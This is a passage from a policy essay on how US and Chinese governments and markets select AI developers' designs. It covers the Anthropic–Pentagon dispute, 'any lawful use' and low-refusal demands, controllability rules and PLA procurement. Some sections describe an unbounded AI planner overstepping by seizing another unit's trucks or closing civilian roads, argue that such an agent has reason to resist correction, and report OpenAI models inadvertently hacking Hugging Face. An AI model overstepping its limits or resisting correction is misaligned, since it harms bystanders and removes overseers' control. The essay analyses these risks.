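| Agreement, $0.1 billion a year | under $5.7 billion (third quarter of 2025) | at least 0.018 | at most 56 |
| Pentagon-related losses, $0.5 billion | $14 billion (February 2026) | 0.036 | 27 |
| Total losses, $3 billion | $14 billion (February 2026) | 0.21 | 3.7 |
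| Total losses, $3 billion | $67.2 billion (third quarter of 2026) | 0.045 | 21 |

The factor falls below 10 in only one row, which compares the whole claimed loss with revenue in February. That comparison probably exaggerates the pressure from the state, because Anthropic was growing too fast for February's rate to represent the year. It took in about $28 billion in the second and third quarters alone, so a $3 billion loss would be well under a tenth of its 2026 revenue.

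Most of the $3 billion would have come from private customers, but losing it counts here as government pressure because the government's orders would have driven those customers away. Based on the February figures, the threatened loss to Anthropic's wider business was about thirty times the value of the agreement.

February's figures are still the right ones for judging Amodei's decision, because he could not know what the company would earn by autumn. He risked perhaps a fifth of its annual revenue at the time to keep two contract terms. That suggests the company had considerable slack, partly because it was growing fast and partly because shareholders couldn't easily overrule its founders. Amodei may also have expected the courts to stop the worst of the government's pressure.

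If a military software firm earned 80 percent of its revenue from the Pentagon, g would be 0.8, and the state would exert as much selection pressure as the market even if the state's covariance were only a quarter of the market's. The figures for Anthropic are therefore a poor guide to smaller developers that specialize in defense.

### Four weeks of the full ban

Anthropic grew after March, and the government's lawyers pointed to its increased valuation to argue, in effect, that the government's threats had been empty. Lin answered that the increase reflected her order, which had restored the company's earlier position while the case went on.

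The dates support Lin. All the measures were in force only from late February until March 26, when her order suspended the ban across federal agencies and the boycott by contractors. The separate designation under the 2018 law remained in effect. What followed therefore shows that Anthropic could prosper while largely shut out of Pentagon work, but not what would have happened if every military contractor had been forced to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Many large companies sell something to the military, including the cloud providers that Anthropic rents computers from.

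Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have grown without the dispute. The publicity may have attracted customers who admired the refusal and repelled others who never said so. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, so even a loss of several billion dollars could go unnoticed.

The exclusion from military work had practical effects. In June the Pentagon announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and would no longer depend on a single provider, according to Fortune (2026). If it needed more than three months to move that much work, it had depended on Claude quite heavily, and an immediate ban would have hurt the military too. At the time of the announcement, Anthropic was also contesting an export control.

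Other parts of the government soon wanted to work with Anthropic again. In April the company gave selected organizations access to Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. It briefed officials, shared the model with government partners and gave national security customers free resources for securing critical software. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had started deploying Mythos, and that White House officials had discussed working with the company. This happened within two months of a presidential order to stop using its technology. A government may punish a developer for its terms and still reward its capabilities, which the market also rewards.

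### How OpenAI, Google and xAI responded

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a memo to employees that later leaked, Amodei called the agreement's safety layer "safety theater." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the agreement respected OpenAI's limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI revised the wording a few days later after public criticism. Altman also said that the government should not have designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, even though OpenAI had taken the business that Anthropic lost.

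xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's standard for classified work earlier in February. Google reportedly agreed to similar terms in April, over the objections of hundreds of its employees.

The order of events only partly supports the idea that the government made an example of Anthropic and the other developers complied as a result. xAI agreed before the punishment, so it can't have been reacting to that, though Hegseth's January memo had already announced what he wanted. OpenAI's agreement came so soon after the break that much of the negotiation must have happened earlier. Only Google had weeks to watch what happened to Anthropic, and it may have needed little persuading, since in February 2025, a year before the dispute, it had dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

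Staff at these companies were more willing to side with Anthropic. According to Clearinghouse, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. In California, 38 people who work for major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the risks of AI. Skilled researchers are scarce, so their objections give a developer some commercial reason to resist the Pentagon's terms, though apparently not enough to stop OpenAI or Google from signing.

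There is little public evidence of how signing affected the developers that signed. The Pentagon's money is small for companies of their size, but an agreement may also bring goodwill from officials who decide about data centers, exports and mergers. It may also drive away employees and customers who dislike military work. Three developers accepted the terms and only Anthropic refused, so any estimate of the covariance depends almost entirely on how Anthropic did. Its growth in 2026 could make refusal look profitable even if refusing didn't cause the growth, just as a run of lucky tosses could make a player in Borel's coin game look skilled.

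### How far fear spreads

The designation was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Anthropic told its customers in March that the letter it received applied only to Claude's use as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. On this reading, a company that built engines for the Air Force could still use Claude for payroll. But after the September ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

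That advice makes sense for a contractor, because another company's model can do most of what Claude does and losing a military contract could be ruinous. When contractors follow it, the government affects more business than it can legally forbid. Competition among developers helps the government, because contractors would have a much stronger reason to read the rule narrowly and keep using Claude if it had no close substitutes.

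Anthropic argued in court that other companies had reason to fear similar treatment. Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the company told the California court the case affected every federal contractor whose views the government dislikes. In its October petition, Anthropic made a similar point about companies that refuse Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The trade associations had told Lin much the same in the spring. Anthropic and the associations all had reasons to emphasize the danger, but the associations' members had no stake in Anthropic's two restrictions and some interest in staying on good terms with the Pentagon.

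Anthropic's prospectus warned that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended, according to Nolan. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) notes that companies routinely warn about changes in government policy, especially if they sell to the government. Few of them, however, have been targeted by name in a presidential order, as Anthropic has.

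The most direct evidence of fear would be a restriction that a developer considered but left out, and no court filing would show that. A young company drafting its first terms of use in late 2026 knows that Anthropic kept its two restrictions and survived, but also that Anthropic could afford to fight two lawsuits at once and that its Pentagon contract was a tiny part of its business. If the young company depends on military sales, it may well leave out such restrictions before any official asks it to.

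## Which traits governments have asked AI developers for

A young AI company that wants to avoid trouble with the US government has to work out what officials want, but in 2026 different parts of the government wanted different things. The Pentagon demanded models with fewer restrictions. Other parts of the government used export rules that led Anthropic to withdraw two models, and reportedly asked developers to pause a line of research.

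For bounded-aim designs, what governments request matters more than how much influence those governments have. In the earlier example of two developers, customers' preferences alone cut the bounded developer's share of the industry from 50 to 40 percent. If half of each company's growth depended instead on a government that treated them alike and would keep each at its present size, the share would fall only to 45 percent. A powerful government that cares about some other trait therefore helps the bounded design a little. If the government preferred the unbounded developer as strongly as customers do, the share would again fall to 40 percent.

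### Any lawful use

The government's most explicit demand was about usage restrictions. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. The order, issued as the AI strategy of the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), also required the department to use models without usage policies that could limit lawful military applications (Department of War, 2026).

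According to Mowshowitz in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, Anthropic's original contract had no such clause, and defense contracts do not typically include such explicit language. A lawsuit by the news site The Intercept made public more than 400 pages of contract papers from the Pentagon's deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The deals' stated purpose, quoted in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), was to build prototypes that "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making," for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting." This purpose is very broad, and it describes what the Pentagon wanted to do with the models but not how the models should pursue a goal.

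An "any lawful use" clause only moves the decision about how a model is used from the company to the military, without changing the model's aims. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal commentary on Hegseth's memo, argues that the clause also shifts responsibility for managing risk to the government. Officials who took that responsibility seriously might become more demanding about how models behave.

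In June, President Trump went further with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which tells national security agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system their personnel depend on. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, criticizes the memorandum for giving only "lip service" to civil liberties.

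This rule is aimed at suppliers that can still shut off the systems they sell. It probably doesn't prevent a developer from selling a system that stops by itself at a level or time its commander chooses. A time limit that only the developer could lift would be harder to sell, because the company could end a military operation by leaving the limit in place.

### Minimal refusal rates

The Pentagon seems to have asked OpenAI for a model that refuses fewer requests. Refusals come from a model's training, so a government that wants fewer of them has to ask for a different model. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a heavily redacted update to OpenAI's 2025 agreement that calls for a version of its technology with "minimal refusal rates." A separate document, which both sides signed on February 6, 2026, indicates that OpenAI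 accepted an update with the same number that day.

OpenAI denies ever agreeing to this wording. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, told The Intercept that the document appeared to be an earlier Pentagon draft, that OpenAI had rejected the language, and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer said to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

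The Pentagon almost certainly wanted the clause, since OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed it. It's less clear how much the Pentagon cared about it. If OpenAI struck the clause and kept its agreement, officials gave way on refusals about three weeks before they moved to blacklist Anthropic over usage restrictions. In that case, developers would have had little to fear from keeping some refusals.

We can also infer almost nothing about a model's aims from a low refusal rate. Companies train public chatbots to decline questions about explosives, but an army has ordinary reasons to ask such questions, so a military version could refuse less often simply because its developer had removed that training.

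### Speed before alignment

Alignment means how closely an AI system's aims match what the people responsible for it intend. In his memo, Hegseth calls moving too slowly a greater risk than "imperfect alignment," which sounds more like a request about aims than anything in the contract papers. He did not explain the phrase, which appears in a paragraph on speed, just before an order to measure how quickly the department deploys AI. He repeatedly describes military AI as a race but names no rival country.

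The orders that accompany this sentence mostly concern safeguards, by which I mean the checks and protections around a model.

Hegseth listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to fast deployment, and he created a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. *Governance as a "Blocker"* argues that this turns oversight from a baseline into a negotiable exception.

Hegseth also wanted the department to have the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a primary criterion for buying them. A developer could still meet this rule if it spent an extra three months building a bounded model before release, but it would miss the deadline if it released an unbounded model to the public and then spent three months bounding it for military use.

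A buyer can accept imperfect alignment without wanting it. A buyer who doesn't check a model's aims won't favor a bounded design for being safer, but has no reason to reject it either, unless the bounds make it slower or less capable.

### Truthfulness and neutrality

The Pentagon's procurement guidance of October 20, 2026, which carries out an executive order against "woke AI," adds requirements rather than making another demand to remove limits. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the guidance gives contracting staff templates for applying two principles. Language models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless a user asks for them or can readily see them.

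The guidance follows the White House's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which requires federal agencies to include these principles in new contracts for language models. That memo mainly requires sellers to explain how they built, trained and modified their models. It bars no particular model, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. The memo also exempts the Defense Department's national security systems, so it may have little effect on the software that plans military operations.

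These principles concern the content of answers, not usage restrictions, refusals or aims. If anything, they suit a bounded predictor such as Scientist AI, whose main function is to express uncertainty.

The required documentation could matter more than the principles. A seller that has to describe its training might reveal a limit on the model's behavior that officials would otherwise miss. This would help the developer if the buyer valued the limit, but hurt it if the buyer saw the limit as a defect or as ideology. Trump has already called Anthropic "woke" in a dispute over contract terms.

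### Requests to hold back

On June 12, 2026, a week after Trump signed NSPM-11, the government issued an export control directive on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers, including Americans, presumably because it had no quick way to exclude only the users the directive covered. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Egan (2026), a former legal adviser at the State Department and the National Security Council, describes the controls as unprecedented. The government lifted them on June 30, after Anthropic made security commitments.

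Those 18 days may have cost Anthropic more than the Pentagon agreement was worth. The company's annualized revenue was about $47 billion in early June, or nearly $130 million a day. If the two models brought in a tenth of that, and customers didn't switch to Anthropic's other models, the loss would have been about $230 million, against at most $200 million for the agreement. The one-tenth share is a guess, but the estimate illustrates how a control on sales can reduce private revenue that a military contract doesn't affect.

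The directive restricted access to the models, and the commitments that ended it concerned security, so it belongs with the demands for safeguards. It pressured Anthropic to protect its models better, and perhaps to be more careful about releasing very capable ones. Anthropic didn't have to change the goals the models would pursue once they were back on sale.

A dispute about cryptography followed in December. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report summarized by Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. The agency wanted any further work to go to a small team that coordinated closely with it. VandeHei (2026) adds in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that both companies, and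 to a lesser extent Google, had told the government about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies paused.

The NSA has since disputed these reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). VandeHei, who names no officials as sources, claims more broadly that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them. He also says the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. If so, developers face a government that removes some limits through its published contract rules while imposing others in private.

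VandeHei reports fears among intelligence officials, including that China could steal the research. Rivalry would then have been a reason to slow American developers down, whereas describing AI development as a race usually implies speeding them up. A stolen discovery may help the rival as much as the country that made it, so a government that wants to stay ahead can still prefer that nobody make the discovery yet.

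The requested pause applies to a company's research program, so it only resembles a limit on the scope of an agent's aims. A laboratory could comply by giving its agents other work, and an agent with unlimited aims would pursue that work as far as it could.

The Pentagon has also asked developers for advice about the dangers of AI. The Intercept found that the contracts include "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises," in which companies predict problems that their coming models might cause. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, disputes that AI companies are especially good at this. But the Pentagon is paying for these predictions, so it evidently worries about some risks of capable AI, even if its leaders consider moving too slowly a greater risk.

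### Weapons that choose their own targets

The oldest American rule considered here is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which dates from 2012. Its 2023 version limits the time and area of each attack. Unlike the other requests, this rule comes close to requiring a bounded aim.

The Department of Defense's directive identifies systems that need an extra review before anyone develops them, according to Lawfare, but it does not ban any type of weapon. It also requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides.

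The rule may also miss the most important software. The directive covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. In *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that people still apply this definition to drones and munitions, although the software that directs them increasingly chooses what to strike. They would extend the definition to any agent that can select and engage targets, whether it runs inside a munition or in a command system. Such planning agents would then need the same review and might be subject to similar limits on time and area.

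NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, 2026. It isn't clear whether the Pentagon has done so. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* suggests that Hegseth's January order implied a reassessment of earlier restraints, so an update could loosen the limits. Congress may oppose loosening them. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force.

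### A planner that obeys and then stops

NSPM-11 also contains the most direct official statement about aims. It requires AI systems to be steerable, meaning people can shape a system's internal behavior "to pursue a given set of objectives," and controllable, meaning people can monitor and correct it. It directs agencies to prioritize research on both. Neither requirement favors unlimited aims, because officials who can choose a system's objectives can include a level at which it should stop. Controllability may count against unlimited aims, since a system that pursues a goal without limit has a reason to resist correction.

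A hypothetical planning system can illustrate how many of the Pentagon's demands a bounded design could meet. In this example, an army brigade needs 400 tonnes of fuel at four bases within 72 hours. An officer tells the system to find a plan that delivers at least 380 tonnes with no more than a 2 percent chance of losing a truck. The system may use only the brigade's own trucks and may search for at most 20 minutes. It gives the officer the first plan that meets both conditions and then stops. If it finds none in time, it gives the officer its best plan and reports the shortfall.

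A developer could sell a system for any lawful use and train it to refuse no more than one request in a thousand. Officers could change its targets, watch it work and shut it down, while the developer would have no way to disable it. This system would meet the published demands for lawful use, steerability and control. Its aim would still have a narrow scope, a time limit and a level of achievement that counts as enough.

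An unbounded planner could refuse just as rarely and differ only in how far it goes to carry out the officer's order. If its goal was to deliver as much fuel as possible, it might reach 399 tonnes by taking trucks from a neighboring brigade or closing a road that civilians needed.

The way officials count refusals could still discourage developers from bounding their systems. Suppose that out of 1,000 requests, the bounded planner refuses one and runs out of time on 30 others. Its refusal rate is 0.1 percent if testers count only the request it declined, but 3.1 percent if they count every request that didn't produce a satisfactory plan. If the Pentagon used the second count, it would be asking the developer to loosen the time limit, perhaps without realizing it. The contract document is too heavily redacted to show which count its drafters meant.

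### Long assignments

The fuel planner's task is easy because it is small. Agent Network, one of the projects in Hegseth's memo, is meant to develop AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution." The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. An agent with such a broad assignment would have many more chances to gain by continuing when a bounded agent would stop.

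A bounded agent managing a brigade's fuel for a 90-day campaign would stop 30 times if it reported back every 72 hours. If an officer needed two hours to approve each new plan, the agent would spend 60 hours waiting, while an agent that never stopped would lose no time. Hegseth ordered officials to track cycle times, and to decide which AI capabilities to fund or drop mainly by how much people use them and how much they affect missions. Officials who followed those measures could easily favor the agent that never stopped, even if they had no view about bounded aims.

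In Price's formula, the covariance between state support and bounded aims would then be negative, because the government rewards speed and agents with bounded aims are slower. Developers would notice which agents won funding and remove the stopping points from their own. Each officer who approved a longer interval between reports might also have a sensible reason for it.

The money behind this pressure could grow quickly. Bondar and Mande report that the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and that its budget request for 2027 was roughly $54 billion. Congress may approve less, and much of the money would go to drones. But if a tenth of the request went to AI models, that would be $5.4 billion a year, 54 times the yearly maximum of Anthropic's Pentagon agreement. Bondar and Mande also want drones that can take a goal and work out how to achieve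 it, because an enemy can jam the link to an operator. Without that link, a drone can't receive instructions, but it can still stop when its time runs out.

In January, Hegseth wanted an "AI-first" force. By autumn, according to Soldier Systems Daily (2026), the Pentagon had a Super Intelligence Office meant to enable an "SI-First" military. The change may be mostly branding, since the office supports existing programs such as the Maven Smart System, the military's targeting and intelligence software, though the name suggests that the Pentagon wants the most capable systems available.

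Some evidence suggests that agents can overstep without anyone asking them to. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner. The incident shows a failure of control at a developer, but it doesn't show that a buyer rewarded the behavior. It led some technology and government leaders to renew their calls for curbs.

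An agent can also carry out a long assignment without having an open-ended aim. Armies already divide campaigns into phases and give each staff officer a limited part. A bounded agent could work the same way, and if officers learned to approve each plan in ten minutes, the 30 stops would take five hours in total. Private customers also want agents that can work for long periods, so some of this pressure would remain if the rivalry with China ended.

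Hegseth's memo leaves officials to decide how the Pentagon measures an agent's effect on a mission. A measure that counts only the fuel that arrives rewards an agent for taking the neighboring brigade's trucks. The planner that stopped at 380 tonnes could score higher if the measure also counts what that brigade lost.

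## Whether the state or domestic competition selects China's developers

The developers that supply the Pentagon earn nearly all their money from other customers. Many American politicians think Chinese developers are in a different position, because Beijing can supply their capital and chips, buy for its army, and decide who may offer a model to the public. Other observers see many private companies cutting prices until almost none makes a profit. If Beijing determines which developers succeed, Chinese officials could make room for AI systems with bounded aims whenever they wanted. If price competition determines which developers succeed, a Chinese developer that chose such a design would probably have even less slack than an American one.

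### State money in private companies

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China argued in a joint report in November 2026 that the state directs China's AI developers. They write that leading developers sustain heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing power, which an annex covers in detail. They think the developers' low prices are part of a plan. China's State Council, its cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence," and researchers at a state academy have written about using cheap exports to make foreigners depend on Chinese technology. The models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them and run them on their own computers.

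The committees have reasons to prefer this explanation. In the headline of its press release on the findings, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the House Select Committee on China accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. Both chairmen are Republicans who want a national effort to build American open models, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). A Chinese state plan is a better argument for that effort than a price war. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees also relied on classified briefings, which readers cannot check.

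Company registers support part of their claim. *Built and Owned* (2026), a report by WireScreen, which sells ownership data, traces the shareholders of five independent developers: DeepSeek, Moonshot, StepFun, MiniMax and Zhipu. None of the 13 direct shareholders of Moonshot's Beijing company is a government body. WireScreen also counted stakes held indirectly through funds. If a city owns half of a fund that owns 10 percent of a developer, the city is counted as holding 5 percent. By this measure, 18 government bodies together hold 18.1 percent of Moonshot. The largest holder among them, the national pension fund, has 7.4 percent.

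That figure probably overstates what officials can control. The city in the example may have no say in how the fund votes, and a pension fund may only want a return. Moonshot's founder also holds a majority, 51.8 percent. The figure is incomplete too, because most of these groups have a parent company abroad, usually in the Cayman Islands, and Chinese registers do not list the parent's shareholders.

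More state money arrived in 2026. Cheng (2026), in *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups*, reports in the state newspaper China Daily that Moonshot had added state-backed funds from Beijing and Shanghai, and describes such deals as a national move toward technological self-sufficiency. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* describes new national AI funds and commitments of hundreds of billions of yuan. But Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, a study of 13 companies, found that China's AI industry relies mainly on selling shares and on bank loans. Rhodium expects state-led investment to keep favoring chips over frontier developers. (Bank loans are not purely private money either, since the state owns China's largest banks.)

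DeepSeek seems to be the most independent of the five. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it from his hedge fund and still holds 81.6 percent of its Chinese company. Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*, reports that in October the company was raising at least $12 billion with backing from Tencent, a private internet company. A national AI fund had taken 0.28 percent in a June round, and on the reported terms it is the only outside investor with a vote. Liang can easily outvote the fund, so it probably gains more information than control from its vote.

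### Chips, permits and exports

Officials can influence a developer without owning shares in it. In *China's Approach to AI*, Yu (2026) sums up Chinese policy with an official slogan: "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show." Governments plan the electricity, data centers, chips and training of researchers, then invite companies to compete, an arrangement Yu calls managed pluralism. Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers get tax breaks and guaranteed buyers. Officials also informally encourage state-linked data centers to move away from Nvidia, though imported chips still dominate at the high end.

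This encouragement can delay a developer. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had urged DeepSeek to train a model on Huawei's chips, and that DeepSeek tried, ran into repeated technical failures, and went back to Nvidia's chips for training. A government that cared only about having the most capable model soonest would not have urged one of its best developers to do this.

The American government also affects which Chinese developers grow. Rhodium reports that Tencent's investment fell during 2025 because it had trouble getting chips amid shifting US export controls, while Alibaba could make its own chips and had better access to data centers abroad. By making chips scarce, Washington has also in effect rewarded Chinese developers for designing models that need less computation. In written testimony to the House Select Committee on China, Kyle Chan described how they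 compensate for the shortage with engineering. Many of their models activate only a fraction of their parameters for each piece of text, and DeepSeek and Moonshot have found ways for a model to handle long documents with less computation.

The Chinese government decides which models the public may use. Its 2023 rules on generative AI kept security assessments, and a 2024 technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee gives developers numerical targets for these assessments. A model should refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a set it ought to answer, so a developer can't pass by training its model to refuse everything. These targets measure which questions a model answers, so a maximizer could meet them.

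Every public chatbot in China has to meet the same targets, so the targets do little to determine which developers succeed. They help explain what Chinese models have in common, but not why DeepSeek is ahead of a competitor that passed the same tests.

In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover deploying restricted models abroad but not access through programming interfaces, and that open-source exports would get simplified licensing. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, reports that the draft would also ban exports of the core technology of models trained on key sensitive state data,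 and of agents that serve national defense.

A developer that wanted to install its models in foreign data centers would then have a reason to build a separate model for the army. The effect may be modest. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) cites a consultant who points out that a control is usually not a ban, and Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports that the commerce ministry calls the revision routine. Public comment closed on November 15, but EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that some companies have had to register transfers in advance since October 16.

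### A price war with public money in it

*Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) argues that market forces have driven China's rise in AI as much as state direction has. In May 2024 ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99 percent, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Two years later DeepSeek permanently cut the price of its V4-Pro model by 75 percent. Companies also poach one another's researchers. Chinese commentators call this kind of competition *neijuan*, or involution, because it exhausts everyone who takes part.

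*Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026) reports that larger models have not ended the price war. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* describes three large companies from other parts of the technology industry starting to build their own models. Prices so far give no sign that Tencent has restrained any developer, though a shared owner might be expected to. Tencent has invested in all five developers that WireScreen studied and sells frontier models of its own, so it loses on one holding part of what it gains on another.

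The House committees' account doesn't easily explain ByteDance's price cut, because ByteDance was trying to win business customers inside China rather than make foreigners dependent. Chinese developers may also earn nothing when foreigners adopt their open-weight models. Airbnb and DoorDash both use such models, and IANS reports that neither had paid the developers. The committees reply that developers are starting to charge, citing new licenses that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. These licenses could be part of a plan to create dependence and then exploit it, but they could also come from companies that gave their models away to get noticed and now need revenue.

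Public money may still be prolonging the price war. Lin reports that more than 30 provincial governments are backing AI companies, often at odds with Beijing's priorities, and that Anhui province's AI plan cites competition with other regions as the reason for its investments. When Zhipu raised state-backed money in early 2025, it agreed to develop a model for Sichuan province with the city of Chengdu and to build a training center there, according to Mo and Goh of Reuters. A province that wants its own AI champion has a reason to keep funding it after customers have left. The company can then keep selling below cost, which hurts competitors without such a backer. When dozens of rivals receive support, they can end up spending it on price cuts, so it gives them less slack than a guarantee would give a single firm.

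Customers seem to have more influence than officials over which Chinese developers gain ground, while public money mostly affects how long the others last. This judgment could be wrong, because public records cannot show how much developers do to avoid trouble. In November 2020, regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to start and shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticized them in a speech. Founders in China know that story, so an official who wants something changed may only need to telephone, and no public record would mention the call.

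### What the army buys

Military contracts are better documented. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, awarded in 2023 and 2024. They found the notices with keyword searches and a language model, and counted anything that might support AI or autonomous systems. The collection therefore includes contracts for drones, simulators and data processing as well as language models.

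The notices name 1,560 winning organizations. McFaul and colleagues looked closely at the 338 that had won at least two contracts, and 243 of them (72 percent) reported no state ownership. However, the money went mainly to state-owned companies.

| Winners of two or more contracts | Organizations | Contracts | Known value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reported state ownership | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
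| State-owned companies | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

(The number of state-owned companies is the remainder after subtracting the other two groups from 338. Their contract count is an estimate from the total value, the average value and the 21 percent of their notices that give no value.)

Firms without reported state ownership made up 72 percent of the organizations, won about 48 percent of the contracts, and received 26 percent of the known value. The shares differ because a count of winners gives the same weight to a firm with two small contracts as to China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned conglomerate that won 90. The average state-owned company in the table received about $6.1 million, while the average firm without reported state ownership received about $415,000. Value is the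 better measure of selection because companies need money to grow, but the count of winners is more useful for judging how many firms have a reason to please the PLA.

McFaul and colleagues relied on what companies say about themselves, so a firm with "no reported state ownership" isn't necessarily private. Judged by its register of direct shareholders, Moonshot would also have fallen into that category. More than a quarter of the notices omit the contract's value, and classified contracts are missing. State-owned companies won 63 percent of their recorded bids and firms without reported state ownership won 61 percent, which suggests that they compete on similar terms. But each notice lists only the three strongest bids, so many losing bids are missing.

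The known values in all 2,857 notices total $535.5 million over two years, less than a twentieth of what DeepSeek was raising in October. A public contract can be worth more than its price, because it may lead to secret contracts or subsidies. Still, the PLA's open purchases look too small to steer a frontier developer, much as the Pentagon agreement was small compared with Anthropic's sales. The PLA's purchases may matter a great deal to specialists. Two-thirds of the firms without reported state ownership started after 2010, and most are much smaller than the conglomerates they compete with.

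### What the army asks for

Contract awards reveal little about what the PLA wanted from the products. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) addresses this by examining more than 9,000 requests for proposals from the same two years. Many concern software that helps commanders make decisions, which the PLA values partly because it sees weaknesses in its own officers. Others are for ways to find ships, submarines and satellites. One request describes a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another is for a library of fake video, audio and text in at least ten languages. The PLA also wanted face recognition, tools to search people's phones, and software to defend its networks.

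Most of these projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, so they were probably experiments. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons among them. Their study lists interests without ranking them. They did not count requests by type, since many were too vague or covered several tasks, and they could not tell which ones led to working systems.

A deadline of three to six months favors a developer that can adapt an existing model quickly over one that wants time to test a new design. Many of the requests also specify a narrow job, such as picking out a submarine in sonar data. Software for that job is narrow because the buyer needs only one thing from it. It makes no plans for a bound to restrain, so buying it doesn't show that the PLA would accept a bound on an agent. The system for controlling 80 aircraft would be a better test, but the published description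 covers only numbers and distance.

### What Chinese officials mean by control

Chinese officials often call for AI that people can control. In 2021 China submitted a paper on military AI to a United Nations arms conference, asking that weapons remain under human control and that people be able to suspend them at any time. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, China called for human control of AI in general. In November 2024 Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

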